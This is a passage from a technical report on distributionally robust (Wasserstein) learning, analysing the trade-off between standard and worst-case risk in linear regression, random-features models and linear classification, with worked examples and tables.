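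| t | Accuracy cost | Worst-case gain | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Training at half the true budget gives three quarters of the available protection and loses a quarter as much accuracy as training at the true budget. At twice the true budget, the worst-case risk is no better than the ordinary model's, and the accuracy loss is four times as large as at the true budget.

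The last column comes from weighing the two risks. Suppose the modeller puts weight w on worst-case risk and 1 − w on standard risk. The trade pays if w(t − t²/2) exceeds (1 − w)t²/2, which simplifies to

$$w>\frac t2 .$$

The constant k cancels, so for small radii the break-even weight does not depend on the data, the norm or the loss, though they do affect the size of the trade-off. The weighted objective is f + wεg, so the best t is w. If the worst case gets a weight of 20%, the best training radius is about a fifth of the feared radius. Training at the full radius would need a weight above one half to do better than break even.

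A negative t corresponds to an optimist, who fits the model to the best distribution in the ball. The accuracy cost is the same as for a pessimist with the same |t|, but the sensitivity rises. *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample* (2021) reports that optimistic solutions are more sensitive than the ordinary sample-based solution, while worst-case solutions are less sensitive.

### Each model has its own worst distribution

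The worst-case gain compares the risks of two models, each under its own worst-case distribution. Blanchet and colleagues describe how the adversary constructs this distribution from the chosen model's loss, so it differs between models. The gain therefore need not appear when both models are evaluated under the same shift.

In the one-covariate example, the ordinary model has a coefficient of 1 and the robust model 0.8995. Every distribution in this table lies within the radius of 0.1:

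| Distribution | Risk of ordinary model | Risk of robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| Worst for the ordinary model | 1.210 | 1.198 |
| Independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 in x | 1.010 | 1.018 |

The adversary in the second row always moves x in the direction that increases the error. Independent noise increases some errors and reduces others, so it adds only ε²θ² to the risk. The robust model reduces this added risk by about 0.002, but its risk on undisturbed data is 0.010 higher. Robust training against this adversary would therefore be a poor response to ordinary measurement noise of the same size.

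For smooth problems, the robust model achieves the full leading-order gain under the distribution that is worst for the ordinary model. If a real shift moves every point a fraction c of the way to its position in that distribution, the robust model outperforms the ordinary one when c exceeds t/2. At t = 1, the shift must go more than halfway.

### What sensitivity measures under other uncertainty sets

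*Worst-Case Sensitivity* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2020) shows that the mean-plus-sensitivity form holds well beyond Wasserstein balls. It calculates the sensitivity for several uncertainty sets, the sets of distributions an adversary may choose from.

For sets that only reweight the observed outcomes, this quantity measures the spread of the losses. With smooth divergences such as Kullback-Leibler, it is proportional to their standard deviation. With total variation, which limits the total change in probabilities, it is half their range. For a Wasserstein ball of order 1, it is the largest increase in loss per unit distance from any observed point to any other location, which can be large even if all the observed losses are equal.

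The difference matters in their inventory example. A seller orders x units before knowing the demand Y. Each unit by which demand falls short of x costs the seller the revenue r less the salvage value q, whatever the order size. Each unit of demand above x costs a shortage penalty s. The Wasserstein sensitivity at order 1 is the larger of r − q and s for every order between the smallest and largest observed demand. Because the sensitivity is constant over that range, ∇g and k are both zero. The robust order equals the ordinary one over a wide range of radii, so it loses no accuracy and gains no protection.

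Gotoh and colleagues conclude that this ball may be a poor choice for inventory problems. On 100 simulated demands with r = 10, q = 0 and s = 4, the ordinary order was 24 units. An uncertainty set that limits how far each outcome's probability can rise lowered the order to 18, and a chi-squared divergence set raised it to 44. Under each set's worst case, the order from the other set was less robust than the ordinary order. By contrast, in logistic regression on the records of 299 heart-failure patients, the seven kinds of uncertainty set they compared gave similar trade-offs between expected loss and its spread.

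One of their results depends on how the budget enters the problem. In their models, the worst-case cost is concave in the size of the set, so the sensitivity overstates the average rate of increase at larger sizes. For squared loss at p = 2, the worst-case risk (√M + ε‖θ‖∗)² is instead convex in ε, so a first-order estimate is too low. In the one-covariate example, it gives 1.20 for the ordinary model instead of 1.21.

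### Does the variance fall too?

In an earlier result, the trade-off is often more favorable. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, study decisions that maximize an expected reward, with a parameter δ that sets the amount of robustness. They prove that the variance of the reward on new data falls in proportion to δ, while its mean falls in proportion to δ². The mean also changes by a term of order δ/n, which can have either sign and disappears as the sample size n grows.

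In their examples, for a portfolio of ten assets fitted to 50 months of returns, δ = 3 reduced the estimated variance of the investor's utility by 42% and its mean by only 0.07%. For logistic regression on 569 breast-cancer records, δ = 0.4 reduced the variance of the log-likelihood by almost 40% and left its mean about the same as under maximum likelihood. These estimates come from bootstrap resampling, which draws new samples from the observed data.

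However, the theorem covers smooth concave rewards and an adversary penalized by a smooth φ-divergence, such as Kullback-Leibler. This adversary can only reweight the sample, and the sensitivity that the robust decision reduces is the variance. The result then follows from the same algebra as above, with a multiple of the variance in place of g.

It does not carry over to Wasserstein balls, whose sensitivity depends on the gradient of the loss. If x and r in the one-covariate example are normally distributed, the variance of the squared error is 2R(θ)², twice the square of the standard risk, which the ordinary model already minimizes. Wasserstein training at a radius of 0.1 raises this variance from 2 to about 2.04, even though the sensitivity falls by roughly a tenth. A low accuracy cost under a small Wasserstein radius therefore does not show that losses vary less on undisturbed data.

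### When the expansion fails

The derivation requires a unique minimizer, which the thermometer example lacks even when noise of variance 1 is added to the response so that no model predicts it perfectly. Any two weights that sum to 1 still give the same standard risk, so H is singular. Under ℓ∞ perturbations at p = 2, however, the sensitivity is 38 for 10x₁ − 9x₂ and 2 for the average. Choosing the average therefore lowers the worst-case risk by 36 per unit of radius, to first order, with no loss of accuracy. Bartl and colleagues' formula for the worst-case value allows for multiple minimizers of the standard risk by using the least sensitive one.

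There may also be no minimizer θ₀ to expand around. For example, if a linear model separates two classes perfectly, the logistic loss keeps falling as the model's coefficients grow.

Kinks in the sensitivity cause a different problem. Under ℓ∞ perturbations, g contains the sum of absolute coefficients, which has no derivative where a coefficient is zero. For a small radius, such a coefficient often stays at zero instead of moving in proportion to ε. Bartl and colleagues note that their result still applies to the square-root Lasso if the ordinary fit has no zero coefficients. Their theorem also excludes models that fit a positive share of the data exactly, unless moving the covariates at those points leaves the loss's gradient with respect to the coefficients unchanged. At an exact fit, the squared loss has zero gradient with respect to the covariates, so the adversary's best direction is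 undefined.

This calculation also depends on the choice of objective. Sauldubois, citing work by Fiechtner and Blanchet, notes that a regret-based objective has no first-order term at the ERM solution. It therefore lacks the slope that the calculation relies on.

Finally, the formulas are accurate only when the radius is small relative to the problem. In the one-covariate example with a radius of 0.5, they give 0.25 for both the accuracy cost and the worst-case gain, while the exact values are 0.33 and 0.38. Determining how the cost and gain diverge at larger radii requires an exact calculation, which is possible for linear regression.

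## The cost in linear regression

Mehrabi and colleagues calculate the two risks exactly for linear regression with squared loss at p = 2, with Euclidean perturbations, fixed responses and unlimited data. (Aolaritei, Shafiee and Dörfler (2022), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions*, study the same kind of estimator when the number of covariates grows in proportion to the sample.)

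The worst-case risk is then (√R(θ) + ε‖θ‖₂)², as derived earlier, so the robust model's coefficients lie somewhere between the least-squares coefficients and zero.

### The models on the Pareto curve

Mehrabi and colleagues trace the Pareto curve by minimizing ηR(θ) + R_ε(θ), where the weight η ≥ 0 says how much extra importance standard risk gets. Both risks are convex in θ, so varying η finds almost every Pareto-optimal model. Write D for E[xxᵀ] and v for E[xy]. The solution is either θ = 0 or

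$$\theta=(D+\rho I)^{-1}v,\qquad \rho=\frac{\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon a}{1+\eta+\varepsilon/a},\qquad a=\frac{\sqrt{R(\theta)}}{\|\theta\|_2}.$$

This is ridge regression with penalty weight ρ. To see where ρ comes from, set the gradient of the weighted objective to zero, which gives

$$\Big(1+\eta+\frac{\varepsilon}{a}\Big)(D\theta-v)+(\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon a)\,\theta=0.$$

The first term pulls the coefficients towards the least-squares fit, where Dθ = v, and the second pulls them towards zero. The ridge weight ρ is the ratio of the second pull to the first. A larger η strengthens the pull towards the least-squares fit and so reduces the shrinkage.

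The equations are circular because ρ depends on a, a depends on θ, and θ depends on ρ. The solution is a fixed point, meaning that computing θ from ρ, then a from θ, then ρ from a returns the same ρ.

At η = 0 the formula simplifies to ρ = εa, the ridge weight that the penalty calculation gave earlier for the fully robust model. A little more algebra, added here, shows that a positive η has the same effect as training at a smaller radius ε′:

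$$\varepsilon'=\varepsilon\,\frac{a+\varepsilon}{a(1+\eta)+\varepsilon}.$$

The Pareto curve for an adversary with budget ε therefore consists of the robust models trained at radii between 0 and ε. If full robustness reduces accuracy too much, a modeller can train at a smaller radius, and the resulting model will still be Pareto-optimal against the original adversary.

### A worked case

Suppose the covariates are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, the true coefficient vector θ₀ has norm 1, and the noise in the response has variance 1. Mehrabi and colleagues prove that the robust coefficients are then a scaled-down copy of θ₀, and that the two risks depend on θ₀ only through its norm. The numbers below were calculated for this report from their formulas.

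With θ = sθ₀, the standard risk is 1 + (1 − s)² and the worst-case risk is (√R + εs)². Minimizing the latter at a training radius ε′ gives

$$1-s=\frac{\varepsilon'}{\sqrt{1-\varepsilon'^2}},\qquad R=\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon'^2}.$$

Let the adversary's true budget be 0.5. ERM keeps s = 1, so its standard risk is 1.00 and its worst-case risk is (1 + 0.5)² = 2.25. Training at the full radius of 0.5 gives s = 1 − 0.5/0.866 = 0.423, a standard risk of 1/0.75 = 1.33, and a worst-case risk of (1.155 + 0.5 × 0.423)² = 1.87. Training at a radius of 0.2 gives s = 0.796, a standard risk of 1/0.96 = 1.04, and a worst-case risk of (1.021 + 0.5 × 0.796)² = 2.01.

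| Training radius | Scale s | Standard risk | Worst-case risk at budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 2.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 2.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.93 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 1.19 | 1.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 1.33 | 1.87 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.56 | 1.89 |
| 0.71 or more | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

As at small radii, most of the protection comes with a small part of the accuracy cost. Training at 0.2 achieves 62% of the largest reduction in worst-case risk (0.24 out of 0.38) with one eighth of the largest accuracy cost (0.042 out of 0.333). The last step, from 0.4 to 0.5, lowers the worst-case risk by 0.02 and raises the standard risk by 0.14.

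Overestimating the adversary does more harm here than underestimating it. The model trained at 0.6 is worse on both risks than the one trained at 0.4. The zero model has about the same worst-case risk as the model trained at 0.2, but its accuracy cost is 24 times as large.

### Collapse to the zero model

The fixed-point equation helps explain why the coefficients vanish at a finite radius. Shrinking the coefficients makes the fit worse relative to their size, which increases the penalty and shrinks them further. In the worked case at a radius of 0.5, the iteration starts from ρ = 0, where a = 1, and the first three updates give ρ = 0.5, 0.79 and 0.98. The sequence levels off at 1.37. At a radius of 0.71 or more, it never levels off.

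Stefansson and colleagues gave the collapse radius for a training sample. With unlimited data and p = 2 it becomes

$$\varepsilon_0=\frac{\|\mathbb{E}[xy]\|_2}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[y^2]}},$$

which is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 in the worked case. For uncorrelated covariates with unit variance, this equals the square root of the share of the response's variance that the covariates explain. A model that explains 10% of the variance collapses at a radius of 0.32, and one that explains 90% collapses at 0.95. No such model survives a radius of 1 if the response contains any noise.

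Whether 0.71 is a large perturbation depends on the number of covariates. With 100 uncorrelated covariates of unit variance, a typical data point has Euclidean length 10, so the zero model becomes optimal once the adversary can move points by about 7% of their length. Such a small movement has a large effect because the adversary moves points only along θ, the one direction that affects the prediction. A random movement of the same length would mostly be in directions that don't affect it.

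If the modeller gives standard risk some weight by minimizing ηR + R_ε, the optimal estimate becomes zero only when ε reaches (1 + η)ε₀, rather than ε₀. With equal weight on the two risks (η = 1), this threshold is 1.41 in the worked case.

### Noise, signal size and budget

Let the noise have standard deviation σ and the true coefficients have norm S, with the covariates still uncorrelated. Training at the true budget ε below the collapse radius then gives

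$$\text{accuracy cost}=\frac{\sigma^2\varepsilon^2}{1-\varepsilon^2},\qquad \text{worst-case gain}=\sigma^2\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon\sigma S\big(1-\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\big).$$

The cost is proportional to the noise variance. Without noise, the cost is zero at every radius below 1, because the true model predicts perfectly and shrinking its coefficients would raise the root mean squared error by more than it lowers the penalty. At radius 1 the two effects balance, and above 1 the fitted coefficients jump to zero.

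Signal size does not affect the accuracy cost below the collapse radius, because the penalty removes a fixed length from the coefficient vector. A longer vector therefore loses a smaller fraction of its length. Signal size does affect the worst-case gain. At a radius of 0.5, doubling S from 1 to 2 raises the gain from 0.38 to 0.52 and leaves the cost at 0.33. Doubling S also raises the collapse radius from 0.71 to 0.89.

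In the plots by Mehrabi and colleagues, the Pareto curve changes with the number of covariates. They draw every coefficient from a normal distribution with variance 1/40, so adding covariates increases the norm of the coefficient vector. They point out that when the covariates are uncorrelated, the curves differ only because of this norm. The plots therefore do not show that having more covariates in itself raises the cost. They also use a radius of 1, at which the fully robust end of each curve has to be the zero model.

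The accuracy cost of full robustness grows with the budget. In the worked case, it is 0.01 at a budget of 0.1, 0.07 at 0.25 and 0.33 at 0.5. Doubling the budget from 0.25 to 0.5 multiplies the cost by about five, while the small-radius approximation predicts a factor of four.

### Correlated covariates

Correlation can raise or lower the cost, depending on how it lines up with the coefficients. Take two covariates of unit variance whose true coefficients have equal size and a joint norm of 1, again with unit noise. If the covariates have correlation c, the variance of the best prediction is 1 + c when the coefficients have the same sign and 1 − c when they have opposite signs. Training at the true budget of 0.5 gives these results (also calculated here):

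| Correlation | Cost, same sign | Gain, same sign | Cost, opposite signs | Gain, opposite signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 1.05 |

As at small radii, the robust model shrinks the coefficients less when they have the same sign and more when the predictions depend on the difference between the covariates. Here it does not use that difference at all at either nonzero correlation in the table. It loses 0.50 in accuracy when the difference still has substantial variance, but only 0.20 when the covariates are nearly the same. The tradeoff strongly favors the robust model in the last row, because the ordinary model fits only slightly better and is much more exposed to perturbations.

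Mehrabi and colleagues find a similar reversal with ten covariates whose correlation fades with the distance between their positions. All their curves start from the same point because the ordinary model's risks, σ² and (σ + ε‖θ₀‖₂)², do not depend on the correlation. At the fully robust end, both risks rise as the correlation goes from small to moderate, then fall as it increases further. They do not explain this, but it is probably because the robust model's coefficients are at or near zero at their radius of 1. When all the coefficients are zero, both risks equal the variance of the response, which can rise and fall with the correlation, depending on the signs of the true coefficients.

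### Any norm, with a limit on each point

The results so far use Euclidean perturbations and an average budget. Dohmatob and Scetbon (2024), in *Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression*, allow any norm and any covariance matrix, but their adversary may move each point by at most ε, which is the p = ∞ case. They assume normally distributed covariates and a linear model with normal noise. This fixes the mean absolute error in the earlier p = ∞ formula at √(2/π) times the root mean squared error:

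$$R_\varepsilon(\theta)=R(\theta)+2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\sqrt{R(\theta)}+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2 .$$

They drop the middle term of the worst-case risk and minimize R(θ) + ε²‖θ‖∗², which is never above the true worst-case risk and never below it by more than a factor of about 1.8. For Euclidean perturbations this is ridge regression with weight ε², so there is no fixed point to solve. However, the resulting model's worst-case risk is only guaranteed to be within that factor of the best attainable.

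Their trade-off theorem asks how robust a model can be if it must also be accurate. Fix a tolerance τ between 0 and 1, and allow only models whose accuracy cost is at most τ² times the variance of the true signal θ₀ᵀx. At τ = 0 only the true model qualifies, and at τ = 1 the zero model does too. Let θ(ρ) be the model that minimizes R(θ) + ρ‖θ‖∗². The theorem has two parts:

- If the tolerance is too small to admit θ(ε²), choose the smaller ρ at which θ(ρ) uses up the tolerance exactly. No other allowed model has a much lower worst-case risk, where "much" means more than a constant factor.
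- If the tolerance admits θ(ε²), that model is within a constant factor of the most robust linear model of all. Giving up further accuracy can then improve the worst case by at most that factor.

The tolerance at which the second part takes over is what they call the "free lunch" threshold. In *Robust Linear Regression*, an earlier version with fuller proofs, Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023) calculate it for uncorrelated covariates with unit variance and Euclidean perturbations:

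$$\tau_{*}=\frac{\varepsilon^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}.$$

At a radius of 0.5 this is 0.2, so the accuracy cost at the threshold is 0.2², or 4% of the signal variance. In the worked case, the model has a scale of 0.8 and a standard risk of 1.04, almost the same as the model trained at radius 0.2 above.

The name suggests a stronger result than the theorem proves. Under the p = ∞ adversary with a budget of 0.5, the threshold model's worst-case risk is 1.85 by the exact formula. The lowest possible value is about 1.76, at a scale near 0.52 and a standard risk of 1.23. A trade-off therefore remains beyond the threshold, but it is small enough to fall within the theorem's constant. ERM's worst-case risk of 2.05 also falls within it. Dohmatob and Scetbon show that for uncorrelated covariates and radii up to 1, the true model is already optimal up to a constant. For a problem of this kind, the theorem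 limits how much the choice of training radius can matter, but a modeller cannot use it to choose the radius.

It becomes informative with very many covariates, where the gap between the true model and the best robust one can exceed any constant. In one example, the covariates are uncorrelated with unit variance, the kth coefficient is 1/k, and the perturbation norm is ℓ∞. The sum of the coefficients grows like the logarithm of the number of covariates d, so an adversary with radius 1/log d can raise the true model's risk by an amount that does not vanish as d grows, even though the radius shrinks to zero. The lowest attainable worst-case risk, however, goes to zero if the noise does.

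With a million covariates and no noise, the radius is 0.072 and the true model has a worst-case risk of about 1.09. Keeping the 48 largest coefficients and setting the rest to zero reduces the worst-case risk to about 0.20 but raises the standard risk from 0 to 0.02, compared with a signal variance of 1.64. Hundreds of thousands of tiny coefficients contribute almost nothing to the predictions, but the adversary can perturb all of their covariates at once.

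Dohmatob and Scetbon find a similar divide under Euclidean perturbations when the covariates' variance along the kth principal direction decays as a power of k. If the squared coefficients of θ₀ along those directions decay faster than 1/k, its norm stays bounded as covariates are added, and the true model is as robust to small perturbations as any other, up to a constant. If they decay like 1/k or more slowly, the norm grows without limit while the variance of the predictions stays bounded, so accuracy and robustness seriously conflict.

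They check this in simulations with 10,000 covariates. As the sample grows, least squares approaches the true model, and its worst-case risk approaches the true model's. That risk is close to the lowest attainable under fast decay, but far above it under slow decay. More data improve accuracy in both cases, but under slow decay even a perfect estimate of the true model is fragile.

### Wider models do not remove the trade-off

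Mehrabi and colleagues examine whether a model more flexible than a linear one could be both accurate and robust. They use a random-features model, a two-layer neural network with fixed random weights in the first layer and a trained output layer. Its prediction is a weighted sum of N nonlinear features, each computed from a random projection of the covariates.

The task is to learn a random quadratic function of ten covariates, with x drawn uniformly from a sphere and noise of standard deviation 2 added to the response. The experiment uses widths N of 250, 500, 750 and 1,000, with 15 random draws of the first layer at each width. It averages over 500,000 simulated points to approximate unlimited data.

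No exact worst-case formula is available for this model, so they use the first-order approximation R + εV. With f the true function and g the fitted one, the sensitivity is

$$V=2\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\big((f(x)-g(x))^2+\sigma^2\big)\,\|\nabla g(x)\|_2^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Both risks fall as the network gets wider, and the curves from different random draws come closer together. But the Pareto curve does not get shorter, and at 1,000 features a lower worst-case risk still requires a higher standard risk.

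The formula for V suggests that the trade-off comes from the noise in the response and that no amount of width would remove it. Extra width can shrink f − g, but it does not change the noise variance σ². Even a network that reproduced f perfectly would have a sensitivity of 2σ times the root mean square slope of f. Flattening the fitted function slightly would reduce that sensitivity while raising standard risk very little, as in the linear case.

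The approximation omits terms of order ε², so these curves apply only to weak adversaries. They don't show whether a wide network would collapse to a constant at some finite radius, as the linear model does. The first layer is also fixed. A fully trained network could adapt its features to the adversary and might reach lower values of both risks than these curves show.

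## The cost in classification, and why it differs from regression

Robust regression models usually lose some accuracy when the response is noisy. A classifier can sometimes avoid this because its error rate depends only on which side of the decision boundary each point falls on. Whether it does depends on the perturbation norm and on how the covariates vary within each class.

### Two Gaussian classes

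Mehrabi and colleagues study classification with a simple model in which the covariates are normally distributed, with mean μ in class +1, mean −μ in class −1, and covariance matrix Σ in both. A linear classifier predicts the sign of θᵀx, with no intercept. They use the 0-1 loss, so both risks are error rates. The adversary has an average budget (p = 2) and cannot change labels.

The distance from a point to the decision boundary is yθᵀx/‖θ‖∗, counted as negative if the classifier is wrong. In this model the distance is normally distributed, and two quantities describe it:

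$$a=\frac{\mu^\top\theta}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}},\qquad b=\frac{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}{\|\theta\|_*^2}.$$

Here a is the separation of the classes relative to their spread, and √b is that spread, measured along the classifier's direction in the same units as the radius. The distance to the boundary has mean a√b and standard deviation √b.

Φ denotes the standard normal distribution function and φ its density. The standard error rate is Φ(−a), which does not involve b. If an adversary can move every point by up to ε, it pushes the correctly classified points within ε of the boundary across it, and the error rate rises to Φ(ε/√b − a).

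With an average budget, the adversary flips the nearest points first, as in the earlier knapsack calculation. At p = 2 the worst-case error rate is Φ(τ − a), where τ solves

$$b\int_0^{\tau}u^2\,\varphi(u-a)\,du=\varepsilon^2 .$$

If the budget is large enough to move every point to the boundary, the error rate is 100%. Mehrabi and colleagues give an equivalent formula based on duality. Their printed version lacks a factor of one half in the budget term, so it gives the worst-case error for a radius √2 times the stated one. The omission affects the scale of their plots but not the argument.

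Raising either a or b lowers the worst-case error, because it moves every correctly classified point further from the boundary, but only raising a lowers the standard error. A trade-off therefore arises when some direction has a smaller a but a larger b than the most accurate direction.

### When one classifier minimizes both risks

If Σ is the identity matrix and perturbations are Euclidean, then b = 1 for every θ. Only a can vary, and it is largest when θ points along μ. That classifier minimizes both the standard and worst-case error rates, so the Pareto curve shrinks to a single point. Mehrabi and colleagues prove this for p = 2. The argument above applies to every order p, because increasing a while b is fixed moves every point away from the boundary.

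Their classifiers have no intercept, which matters when one class is more common. Suppose 80% of cases belong to class +1, ‖μ‖₂ = 1 and each point may move by up to 0.5. The intercept that is most accurate on unperturbed data gives error rates of 11.2% on those data and 20.8% in the worst case. The intercept with the lowest worst-case error gives 13.7% and 18.6%. (These error rates, like the figures in the examples below, were calculated for this report.) Both classifiers use the same direction, but the robust one assigns more cases to the common class. The result that the trade-off vanishes therefore also depends on the boundary passing midway between the two means.

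### How the trade-off returns

Under the ℓ∞ norm, ‖θ‖∗ is the sum of the absolute coefficients, so b depends on direction even if Σ is the identity. A classifier that uses a single covariate has b = 1, while one that weights d covariates equally has b = 1/d. Spreading weight over many weak covariates improves accuracy, but the adversary can perturb them all at once.

For example, suppose one covariate has class means of ±1 and 100 others have class means of ±0.2, all independent with unit variance. The most accurate classifier on unperturbed data weights each covariate by its mean and misclassifies 1.3% of cases. If every covariate can move by up to 0.3, its worst-case error rate is 72%. A classifier that uses only the first covariate misclassifies 16% of unperturbed cases and at worst 24% of perturbed ones, and no linear classifier through the origin has a lower worst-case error. If the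 total Euclidean movement is limited to 0.3 instead, the mean-weighted classifier misclassifies at most 2.6% of cases.

Unequal variances bring the trade-off back for Euclidean perturbations too. The following example is new here, not one from Mehrabi and colleagues. Let the class means be ±(1, 0.3) and the covariance diag(1, 0.01). The second covariate has the smaller difference in means but a standard deviation of only 0.1, so on undisturbed data it is much more informative than the first. The most accurate direction is Σ⁻¹μ = (1, 30), which relies almost entirely on it. Each point may move by 0.5:

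| Direction θ | Error, undisturbed | Error, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 30) | 0.08% | 94% |
| (1, 10) | 0.2% | 77% |
| (1, 5) | 1.3% | 52% |
| (1, 2) | 5.8% | 32% |
| (1, 0.73) | 11% | 27% |
| (1, 0) | 16% | 31% |

The class means are only 0.6 apart on the second covariate, so a perturbation of 0.5 can carry most points past the midpoint. The means are 2 apart on the first covariate, so the same perturbation does less damage there.

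Using the first covariate alone is robust but sacrifices more accuracy than necessary. The direction (1, 0.73) is more accurate and has the lowest worst-case error, though it still lowers accuracy by 11 percentage points. As in regression, the first part of the protection reduces accuracy only slightly. Moving from (1, 30) to (1, 5) lowers the worst-case error by 42 points and raises the standard error by 1.2.

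Mehrabi and colleagues plot the trade-off for ten covariates with randomly drawn class means. When Σ is the identity, the curve is a single point under the Euclidean norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a larger budget gives a longer curve, as in regression. Correlation between covariates shifts the curves in no simple pattern, because its effect depends on how μ aligns with Σ.

### Weighted sums can miss part of the Pareto curve

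Mehrabi and colleagues trace these curves by minimizing weighted sums of the two risks, as they did for regression. They justify this by stating that the 0-1 loss is convex in θ, which would make both risks convex, but the loss is not convex. A convex function that stays between 0 and 1 for every θ must be constant, and an error rate varies with θ. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, correctly describe the 0-1 loss as discontinuous and non-convex.

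A model that minimizes a sum with positive weights on both risks is still Pareto-optimal. But if part of the Pareto curve lies above a straight line between two other attainable points, no weighted sum will select the models there. This happens in the example with means ±(1, 0.3) when the budget of 0.5 is an average with p = 2:

| Direction θ | Error, undisturbed | Error, worst case at p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
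| (1, 30) | 0.08% | 100% |
| (1, 5) | 1.3% | 96% |
| (1, 2) | 5.8% | 72% |

All three are Pareto-optimal. Let w be the weight on standard error relative to worst-case error. The direction (1, 5) has a lower weighted sum than (1, 30) only if w is below about 3.5, and than (1, 2) only if w is above about 5.3. No weight satisfies both conditions. The theorem's claim to give the whole Pareto curve is therefore wrong in general, although the points it finds with positive weights are valid. A modeller could find the remaining points by capping standard error and minimizing worst-case error under that cap.

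### Length and direction

Multiplying all coefficients by the same positive number changes a regression model's predictions but not a classifier's labels. This explains most of the difference between the two problems.

In the regression example with uncorrelated covariates, the robust model's coefficients had the same direction as the true ones, so it lost accuracy only because they were shorter. Shrinking a classifier's coefficients in the same way would not change its error rate, with or without an adversary, because the boundary θᵀx = 0 would not move. A linear classifier through the origin loses accuracy only if robustness requires coefficients with a different direction.

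When the direction has to change, accuracy can fall sharply even if the classes barely overlap. In that regression example, robustness caused almost no loss of accuracy when the response had little noise. In the classification example, the best classifier misclassifies fewer than 0.1% of cases, but the most robust one misclassifies 11%. The second covariate separates the classes well only when it is unperturbed, and the first leaves them overlapping.

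Training with a surrogate loss makes the length of the coefficient vector matter again. Penalized logistic regression, for example, shortens the vector, which moves the predicted probabilities towards one half. With two Gaussian classes, identity covariance and Euclidean perturbations, the margin yθᵀx has mean μᵀθ and variance ‖θ‖₂². For any given length, the direction μ therefore minimizes the average of every loss that falls as the margin grows, and robust training changes only the length. The average logistic loss on undisturbed data rises but the error rate does not, so the loss of accuracy affects only users who need calibrated probabilities.

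### Growth of the worst-case error at small radii

For squared loss, the worst-case risk initially rises in proportion to the radius. Under an average budget, the worst-case classification error rate rises more steeply, and the gradient-based sensitivity formula captures none of the increase.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright write the problem in terms of each point's distance D to the nearest misclassified input, which is zero for points already misclassified. They set the budget as an average transport cost. With squared distance as the cost and ε² as the budget, their duality formula becomes

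$$R_\varepsilon=\min_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^2+\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-\lambda D^2)\big]\Big\}.$$

Flipping a point gains 1 and costs λD², so the adversary flips every point closer than r = 1/√λ.

Suppose the distances of correctly classified points have a positive density g at the boundary. For small r, the share of cases within reach is about gr, and moving them uses

$$\int_0^r u^2 g\,du=\frac{g r^3}{3}$$

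of the budget. Setting this equal to ε² gives r = (3ε²/g)^(1/3). The added error is gr, so

$$R_\varepsilon-R\approx(3g^2)^{1/3}\,\varepsilon^{2/3}.$$

The exponent is 2/3 because flipping points very near the boundary uses so little of the budget. Halving r halves the number of flipped points but cuts the budget they require to an eighth.

In the Gaussian model, g = φ(a)/√b, which is 0.242 when a = b = 1. The approximation then gives an increase of 12 percentage points at a radius of 0.1 (the exact figure is 13) and 2.6 points at a radius of 0.01. With a per-point budget, the increase is about gε, or 2.4 and 0.24 points at these radii. For other orders p, the same calculation shows that the increase grows like ε^(p/(p+1)), which is the square root of ε at p = 1 and approaches linear as p increases.

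For squared loss, the accuracy cost is of order ε² at small radii. For the 0-1 loss at p = 2, repeating that calculation with ε^(2/3) in place of ε gives a cost of order ε^(4/3), provided that both the standard error and the boundary density vary smoothly with direction. A radius ten times smaller then reduces the accuracy cost about 22-fold, compared with 100-fold for squared loss. The cost at this order is zero if the boundary density is at a minimum in the most accurate direction.

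The density near the boundary thus plays the same role as the size of the gradient does for smooth losses. According to Le and colleagues, Yang and Gao (2022) also relate the regularizing effect of Wasserstein DRO under 0-1 loss to the radius and this density.

### Maximum margins and the ramp loss

A finite sample has no density at the boundary. There is a gap between the boundary and the nearest correctly classified point, and at a small enough radius the adversary cannot afford to move even that point's full mass. Ho-Nguyen and Wright analyse this case at p = 1. Let ρ be the lowest training error rate any classifier in the class attains, and γ the largest gap among the classifiers that attain it. For small ε the lowest worst-case error is then exactly

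$$\rho+\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

The robust classifier has the widest margin among those with the fewest training errors, so it gives up no training accuracy. A per-point budget smaller than γ gives a weaker guarantee. On separable data, every classifier with a margin above that budget has a worst-case error of zero, so the objective doesn't single out the one with the widest margin.

For n equally weighted points, the result requires ε < γ/n. With 1,000 points and a gap of 0.5, the radius must be below 0.0005. At larger radii, the robust classifier maximizes the average distance to the boundary among the closest points, counting misclassified points as distance zero. The fraction of points in this average equals the worst-case error rate. Ho-Nguyen and Wright identify this average as a conditional value-at-risk, a measure used in finance for the average of the worst outcomes. Accuracy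 on the training data can fall because the robust classifier may misclassify a few more points if this moves the boundary farther from enough others.

For linear classifiers at p = 1, they show that minimizing the worst-case error is equivalent to solving

$$\min_{w,c}\ \varepsilon\|w\|_*+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L\big(y_i(w^\top x_i+c)\big),\qquad L(m)=\min\{1,\max(0,1-m)\}.$$

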